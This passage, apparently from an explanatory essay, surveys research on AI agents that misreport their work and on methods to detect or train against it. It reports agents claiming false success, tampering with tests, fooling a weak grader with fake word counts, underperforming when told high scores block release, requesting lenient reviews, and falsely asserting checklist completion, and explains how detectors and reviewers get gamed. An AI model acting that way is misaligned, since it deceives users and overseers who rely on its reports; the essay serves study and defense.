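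The researchers then had 200 people use assistants built on another model, Llama-3-8B. Right after the conversation, people rated the assistant trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the first assistant's rating was 2.65 and the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. A developer who compared the two assistants by immediate satisfaction would have seen almost no difference.

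Hindsight works only if the evaluator looks far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps leaves an error of at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ)

when comparing the value of two policies. Here γ is the discount factor and R is the largest possible difference in reward at a single step. If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A fault in a program that appears six months later would escape any short simulation. Some mistakes never come to light at all. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer who wrongly heard that no product was suitable would not have found out.

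*RLHS* tested assistants that give advice, not agents that carry out work. For a coding agent, developers can often run the finished program instead of simulating the outcome. Cursor also uses a rough form of hindsight when it checks whether edits remain in the code. Simulation is more useful when the real outcome is slow or expensive to observe, but the simulator has to be trustworthy. Qwen-AgentWorld learned to predict success because its own grader gave higher scores to predictions of success.

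### Rewarding an admission of failure

An agent that fails and admits it usually earns no more than one that fails and claims success. OpenAI changed this when training GPT-5 by giving the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks required network access that the agent didn't have, or were far too large. In other tasks, the developers disabled a tool or made it return errors, or removed something essential, such as the image that a question was about. Because the developers had created the obstacles, they knew any claim to have completed the task was false.

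The table compares GPT-5's reasoning model with o3. The first two rows give the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined | 44% | 53% |

GPT-5 improved most on the tests that most resembled the training tasks. It still failed to decline almost half the time on the broader set of unanswerable questions. In coding, it was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of 11 kinds of obstacle.

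OpenAI also trained GPT-5 against sycophancy by scoring how sycophantic its responses were and using the score in the reward. In early measurements of the faster, non-reasoning model, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This approach requires a grader that can recognise the unwanted behaviour from the text of a reply. Overclaims often can't be recognised from the text alone, which is why the impossible tasks were useful.

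Extending the reward for admitting failure to tasks that are possible but difficult can discourage real attempts as well as false claims of success. Suppose a real success earns 1 point, an honest admission of failure earns a, and each attempt deducts 0.1 points for computation. After failing, the agent could also claim success, which fools the grader with probability q and earns 1 point if it does. Admitting failure has the higher expected reward only if a is greater than q. But raising a also reduces the benefit of trying. Before the deduction, an agent with probability p of succeeding gains only p(1 − a) on average by trying, so it does better to admit failure at once whenever this is less than 0.1.

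| Chance that a false claim fools the grader | Smallest reward that makes honesty pay | Agent gives up if its chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Just over 0.2 | About 12.5% |
| 50% | Just over 0.5 | About 20% |
| 80% | Just over 0.8 | About 50% |

If the grader misses many false claims, developers have to reward the agent so much for admitting failure that it stops attempting tasks it could complete half the time. Catching more false claims lets developers lower that reward, which gives the agent more reason to keep trying.

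Misreporting has continued in OpenAI's later models, as Smyth and colleagues found with GPT-5.6. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6's misbehaviour sometimes included lying to users, although even the highest rate in OpenAI's test was about 0.25% of coding tasks. These comparisons can't show whether rewarding admissions became less effective, because the models differ in many other ways.

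### Confessions

In ordinary training tasks, developers often don't know whether the agent has fallen short, so they can't tell which admissions to reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train for honesty without knowing whether the agent fell short.

After the model answers, it receives a message requesting a second output, the confession. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

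OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is higher, and depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

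Another experiment tested whether the model would also learn to fool the grader of its confessions. The model had to write sentences with an exact number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the grader increasingly accepted such answers. The same weak grader scored the confessions, but they still became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

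*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty might be the easier strategy. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a program that only passes the tests. Cheating then earns more reward than honest work. If the model later denies having cheated, the grader may also have a 50% chance of believing it. But a true confession can identify the exact trick, so it is easy to confirm. If the grader accepts true confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than denying.

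That argument works only when a confession can point to something specific. The critique *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* argues that a confession reporting no problems is as hard to verify as the work itself. It says the method can help while models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with, but that this probably won't last.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say clearly that it had failed to meet an objective. Results seemed to get worse on one test in which the model was told that a high score would prevent its release. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that this was to keep its score down. The researchers warn that a model might confess honestly only to problems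 that people think to ask about.

Confessions also leave the original incentive in place. An agent could report reviewing 80 files, earn a high score for the report, and then confess to opening only 11. OpenAI presents the method as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it. The user benefits only if someone reads the confession and acts on it.

### Checking the steps behind a result

Evaluators who see how an agent worked can reject results that it obtained illegitimately. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team did this for coding tasks, using an automated review of the agent's commands, file reads, web access and edits in each run. Runs in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs, so rewarding test results alone would encourage the agent to look for existing solutions. Runs in which it tampered with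 the testing software passed only 41% of the time.

The team then used this kind of monitoring in training, along with a filter that removed tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests. Across three sets of software problems, the share the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The overall pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have thought the model had got worse.

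The filter was needed because a test can also measure the wrong result. Some tests in the collection had nothing to do with the task description, and others required the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake. The filter, an AI agent that could read the code and run commands, was much better at judging whether instructions were clear than whether the tests matched them. Even the best version was right only 76% of the time when it approved a task's tests as matching the instructions.

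### Linking claims to evidence

To check one sentence in the report, a reviewer may have to search hundreds of transcript steps for the relevant ones. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that organises the transcript around the agent's claims. The tool runs alongside the agent and copies its messages, tool calls and results. A second AI model groups these into units of work and links them with labels such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the report, follow the links to the test or file behind it, and open the original record.

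In one example, an agent added a function to a software library for finding the shortest path through a series of points. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handled missing points, added a safeguard and wrote another test. In its final message, the agent reported one passing test run, while LEDGER showed which test covered which behaviour.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two tasks but didn't test whether it helped people find more errors. The copied records are reliable, but the links between them are a model's interpretation and may be wrong. A neat diagram could therefore still make a weak claim look well supported to the reviewer. For this reason, the researchers describe the diagram as an aid and keep the original records available.

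Even an accurate record may be incomplete. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party under review can't establish that nothing was left out. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) addresses this problem for published evaluations of agents by having researchers commit to a signed list of planned experiments before running any, so that a missing result is visible. Its software then marks each reported claim as passed, invalid or inconclusive. In a test with 11 deliberate faults and 8 valid cases, it caught every fault and raised no false alarms.

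The same idea would work for the review of 80 files. If the user's software listed the files before the agent started and recorded each one the agent opened, the list would show 69 unopened files, which the agent's own summary of "the files I reviewed" would not reveal.

### An automatic check of work reports

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that checks an agent's report against the record of its work. It uses GPT-6 Astra, guided by the categories of false claim that the researchers had found in real sessions. The tool picks out each checkable claim, looks for relevant evidence, and labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, with reasons. The researchers compared it with the same model given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims. They gave both methods the same reports and records and scored them on 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

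| Measure | Simple request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 59.71% | 86.98% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 78.75% | 90.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 80.42% | 93.06% |

Macro-F1 combines the share of each kind of claim that a method finds with how often its labels are right, and weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally. FaithDetector's lead of about 13 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Even the simple request was enough to find most of the false claims, which suggests that recent models are useful for checking claims when they can see the records.

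The tool caught one report that described a list as having "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a button to load more items. It also wrongly flagged an agent's claim that an installation had created a particular file. The agent hadn't confirmed this, but the installation normally creates that file, and the researchers accepted the claim.

About a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful. The detector's alarms would be less reliable for a more honest agent. If only 5% of that agent's claims were unfaithful and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about a third of the alarms would be wrong. The researchers also warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

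FaithDetector checks the claims in a report, so an agent could avoid being flagged by claiming less. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate, and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same score for the work, but the accurate report should get the best score for reporting. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but one was unfinished. The best correction would name the unfinished tooltip and keep the claim about the other six, because withdrawing the whole claim would hide the work that was done. Nobody has yet shown that training with such scores makes reports more accurate without reducing the amount of work agents complete.

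### When the result itself is hard to judge

Records can prove that an agent opened all 80 files, but not that it understood them. There may be no way to test a research plan or a strategy document, and experts may disagree about whether it is good. Even an evaluator with the complete transcript can mistake a careful-looking process for good work.

The Qwen Team says a good check must be cheap enough to use throughout training, reflect what the user wanted, and withstand an agent that is learning to exploit it. The team thinks most existing methods meet only two of these requirements. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but cover only a small part of what the user wants. AI graders can cover much more but are easier to exploit. Expert reviewers are accurate and hard to fool, but too expensive to judge every run.

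Developers can base rewards on the consequences of an agent's work if those eventually become clear. They can score a forecast when its date arrives, or test a research idea in an experiment. For other work, they can still reward the agent for accurately reporting what it did, which would at least help the user judge how much to trust the work. An agent that reports "I considered three options and tested none of them" may have done poor work, but the user knows to check it.

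Better reporting can't fix shallow work, because an agent that describes its shallow work honestly would pass every check on its report. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that models often seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. He suspects that the causes are partly different from those of overselling.

### Checklists, smaller tasks and reviewers

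People who use agents can change how the agents work, though not how developers trained them. Greenblatt tried several ways to stop Claude Opus 4.5 from leaving large tasks unfinished. Telling it to be thorough and resist stopping early often had no effect. A checklist to complete before finishing helped somewhat, and requiring a separate AI reviewer helped more.

The agent found ways around these measures. It would fix some of the problems on the checklist and skip the remaining steps, or describe a problem as future work instead of fixing it. If Greenblatt gave it a budget, it used the budget as a reason to stop. He also added a program that wouldn't let the agent finish until it wrote a set sentence saying it had completed the checklist, but the agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it hadn't completed the checklist.

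Another agent also helped by dividing the work into smaller tasks, checking what was missing after each one, and assigning the rest to a new agent. Skipped work is easier to notice in a smaller task, and a new agent doesn't start with a nearly full context window. The complete system mostly solved the problem of unfinished work, but it was slower and produced bloated results.

For the next model, Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the agent spent too long going through the steps unproductively. Without a thorough checklist, it often skipped parts of the task. Greenblatt settled on a shorter checklist with separate checks by other agents.

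Reviewers usually assessed simple work reasonably well when Greenblatt told them to be critical and ignore existing descriptions. But on harder work, an agent's write-up could convince them that the agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that wrote the instructions for their own reviewers sometimes asked for a less critical review. Runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer than runs that made more progress.

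These findings suggest that the user, not the agent, should write the reviewer's instructions, and that the reviewer should see the files and test results before the agent's description of them. Greenblatt estimates, as a single user, that measures designed for his tasks solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. He doubts that a general-purpose system would have done as well without his judgement about what to check.

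Yang and colleagues propose a simpler approach, asking agents to report what they checked, under what conditions, and what they left unchecked. The agent that assured a user the plugin would start normally could have reported that the plugin started with a stand-in program and still needed testing with the real one. The user would then have known what to expect. The researchers haven't tested whether such reports change what users decide.

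### Every check can become a performance

Any check that affects an agent's reward also gives the agent something new to satisfy. Suppose an agent makes 20 false claims in every 100 reports. A detector catches 95% of one kind of false claim and 20% of another, and the agent makes ten of each. Training penalises the claims that the detector catches. For simplicity, assume that this removes each kind in proportion to how often it is caught.

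| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that are easy to detect | 10 | 0.5 |
| False claims that are hard to detect | 10 | 8 |
| Alarms | 11.5 | 2.1 |
| Share of false claims that the detector catches | 57.5% | 24% |

Training has more than halved the number of false claims, so the detector was worth using. But alarms have fallen by 82%, which makes the agent look more honest than it is, and most of the remaining false claims are ones the detector misses. The example also assumes that the agent learns no new kinds of false claim, though Yang and colleagues warn that this could happen if developers train against an imperfect detector.

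Something similar can happen without training. Greenblatt noticed that reviewers judged a project less accurately when the agents working on it had used regular AI reviews to decide what to do next. He suspects that the agents had in effect optimised the project to satisfy a reviewer, and that this also helped it satisfy other reviewers.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents improve, so developers have to keep updating their checks. Developers could also keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure how honest an agent has become. Those checks would stay informative for longer, but not indefinitely, because a developer who repeatedly releases whichever version scores best on a check is still selecting agents that are good at passing it.
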